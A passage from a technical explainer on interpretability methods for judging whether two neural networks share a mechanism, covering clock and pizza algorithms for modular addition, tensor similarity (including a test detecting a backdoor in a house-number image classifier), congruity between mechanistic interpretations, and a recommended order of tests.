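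Representation similarity scores depend on which step of the computation is compared. With one circle and a large odd modulus, the CKA between the pizza algorithm's midpoints and the clock algorithm's (cos(α + β), sin(α + β)) is 0. One step later, the pizza has effectively computed the clock's two numbers multiplied by |cos((α − β)/2)|, and CKA rises to about 0.81.

In trained networks, *The Clock and the Pizza* reports sharp switches between the two algorithms as the width of the networks and the strength of their attention (the part that combines information from different positions) changed. Networks often ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and some used more complicated solutions.

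*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are more alike than this suggests, describing both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4. In one pizza network for addition modulo 59, the strongest frequency in one group of neurons was 15, so the group's activity repeated about every 59/15 ≈ 3.9 numbers. A neuron in that group that responds strongly to one number therefore also responds strongly to numbers 4 higher or lower, which gives a rough remainder on division by 4. Other groups have other frequencies, and together the groups identify the answer. Clock networks showed the same pattern.

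*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the shapes of the networks' activity. The first layer represents the pairs of numbers either as a torus, with one circle for each number, or as the disc of midpoints in the pizza mechanism. The shape depends on how the network aligns its codes for the two numbers. The paper treats the disc as a flatter member of the same family as the torus, and finds that later layers turn either shape into the same ring of logits.

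These accounts are compatible with the earlier one. Halving a number's coordinates affects the two ideal algorithms differently, so their individual steps differ, but they can still share a broader strategy of combining several periodic signals. Whether two networks "use the same mechanism" therefore depends on how detailed the description is. All of this evidence comes from modular addition, and few tasks have such an orderly structure.

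### Comparing whole functions from the weights

Working out an algorithm by hand is slow, and for some networks one can compare the functions by calculation. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, define a measure called tensor similarity for networks that replace ReLU and similar functions with multiplication. Their basic layer is

output = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

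L, R and D are weight matrices, x is the input with a 1 appended, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each output is therefore a sum of products of two inputs, such as 3x₁x₂ − x₂². A table of coefficients, called a tensor, records how much each product contributes.

Two such tables can differ even if the functions are the same. A unit with L = (1, 0) and R = (0, 1) computes x₁x₂, and so does one with L and R exchanged, but the first table assigns the coefficient to x₁x₂ and the second to x₂x₁. Tensor similarity first averages the coefficients over all orders of the inputs, which is called symmetrisation. It then takes a form of cosine:

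similarity = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

For a single layer, ⟨A, B⟩ is the average dot product of the two networks' outputs over random inputs from a standard normal distribution. A formula gives this average from the weights, so no data are needed. The similarity score is ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖‖B‖), where ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. For example, the similarity between x₁x₂ and x₁x₂ + x₁² is 0.5. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a score of 1 means that one network's outputs are a positive multiple of the other's on every possible input.

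Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure on a one-layer network learning addition modulo 113. They compared checkpoints from throughout training, which showed the usual grokking delay. The similarities formed three blocks, corresponding to the random start, the period of memorisation and the final solution. Checkpoints with equally perfect training accuracy could therefore compute very different functions. The network also kept reorganising after validation accuracy was perfect, and the frequencies it used settled only near the end of training.

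In another experiment, they added a backdoor to a network that reads house numbers, so that a small black diamond in the corner of an image made the network answer 9. This worked 96% of the time, and the change could not be detected from accuracy on clean images. The table shows how well different measures separated checkpoints from before and after the backdoor. Each figure is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them.

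| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine between the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs worked best, but only for someone who already knew about the diamond. Choosing the output for 9 also requires a clue. In a forum post about the work, also titled *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, the researchers say that tracing the change to particular weights could identify this output, and that the change also affected the output for 4. They add that tensor similarity can show where two networks differ, but not what the difference is.

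The method's main restriction is that it doesn't apply to ordinary ReLU networks or standard transformers. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that multiplicative networks can perform about as well as standard ones, but someone with two trained ReLU networks would have to retrain them as multiplicative networks, and would then be comparing different networks. The experiments also mostly compare checkpoints from one training run, where even the raw weights remain fairly comparable.

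A commenter on the forum post objected that, for language models, much of the measured difference might come from random, meaningless strings of text. One of the researchers replied that they wanted to detect such differences, and that the formula can give more weight to realistic inputs.

Two networks can compute the same function through different intermediate steps. For example, one network might compute x₁x₂ with a single unit, while another computes (x₁ + x₂)²/4 with one unit and (x₁ − x₂)²/4 with a second, then subtracts the second from the first. The tensor similarity of these networks is 1, but deleting the first network's only unit makes its output always 0, while deleting the other network's second unit leaves (x₁ + x₂)²/4.

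Two deeper networks can compute the same function and still get a low similarity score, because the method symmetrises one layer at a time. Full symmetrisation would take too much computation. Suppose one two-layer network first computes x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, another first computes x₁x₃ and x₂x₄, and each then multiplies its two results. Both output x₁x₂x₃x₄, but their similarity is 0 by the paper's layer-by-layer formula. A score of 1 still guarantees that two deep networks have proportional outputs.

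### Equivalent interpretations

A mechanistic interpretation describes the algorithm that a network uses for a task. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks share an interpretation without first identifying it. They call the networks that an interpretation describes its implementations, and they define two interpretations as equivalent if they have the same implementations.

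Nobody can list every implementation, so the method samples some. It starts from each network's circuit, the set of components that drive its behaviour on the task. Removing or disturbing components outside the circuit gives variants that should still use the same algorithm. The comparison then goes as follows:

1. Make two variants of network 1 and two variants of network 2.
2. Check whether the first variant of network 1 is at least as close to its sibling as to a variant of network 2. Closeness here means how well linear maps turn one representation into the other.
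3. Do the same starting from network 2.
4. Repeat n times and count the total number of yes answers, s.
5. Compute congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, each answer is yes about half the time, so s/n and congruity are both about 1. If variants are always closer to their siblings, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks with known algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers were a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also reflected broader similarities in strategy.

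The second test used language models that complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, compared with 0.13 between families. But two of the Pythia models had unexpectedly high congruity with particular GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only speculate about the reason.

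In GPT-2, congruity between the tasks of predicting the next token and identifying parts of speech was 0.48 over all tokens. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, as one might expect if those depend mostly on grammar.

The method still requires someone to find each network's circuit, and in the language-model test the circuits came from the same studies that supplied the expected answer. The result also depends on the choice of variants. If the disturbances are so large that a network's variants hardly resemble each other, two unrelated networks can look indistinguishable. If a network has almost no spare components, its variants will be nearly identical, and even a good match from another network will seem distant.

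The result also depends on the inputs, as in every other test. In each of the two networks that copy equal numbers, one can disturb the hidden unit that the output ignores. On equal numbers, the remaining useful activity is the same in both networks, so congruity is high. On unequal numbers, one network's variants reliably preserve the first number and the other's preserve the second, so congruity falls to about 0.

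Sun and Toneva prove that, under certain conditions, representation similarity is necessary and sufficient for interpretive equivalence. Whether two networks count as equivalent under their definition depends on the chosen level of detail, as in the dispute over clocks and pizzas. Two sorting algorithms may count as equivalent if they are described only as "sort, then check", but as different if the description includes how they sort.

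### The order of the tests

The cheapest tests should come first, because they can rule out a shared mechanism early or show which layers deserve closer study.

| Step | If the networks match | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare outputs on training, held-out and unusual inputs | They may share a mechanism | They compute different functions, though some steps may be the same |
| 2. Match activations directly at each layer | A linear map relates the layers on these inputs | The layers may still carry the same useful information |
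| 3. Stitch with a connector trained on the task, and run the controls | The receiver can use the sender's information, and if random clusters fail, this takes more than labels | The layers are probably incompatible, if self-stitching works and several attempts fail |
| 4. Intervene on corresponding parts | Those parts have the same role on the inputs tested | The parts have different roles, or the correspondence is wrong |
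| 5. Read the algorithm from the weights, or estimate congruity if the circuits are known | They share an algorithm at the stated level of detail | They differ at that level, but may agree in a broader description |

Tensor similarity belongs with step 1 for networks of the right type, because it compares outputs over all inputs.

An ideal clock and an ideal pizza for addition modulo 113 would pass the first step because they give the same answer for all 12,769 pairs of numbers. Direct matching would find no linear relation between the pizza's midpoints and the clock's products, but it would find a fairly good match one step later. Stitching the networks together at that later step would work, because the pizza's activity there points in the same direction as the clock's. Halving one number's coordinates would then show that the networks combine the two numbers differently, even though they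 share the circular code and the way of reading out the answer.
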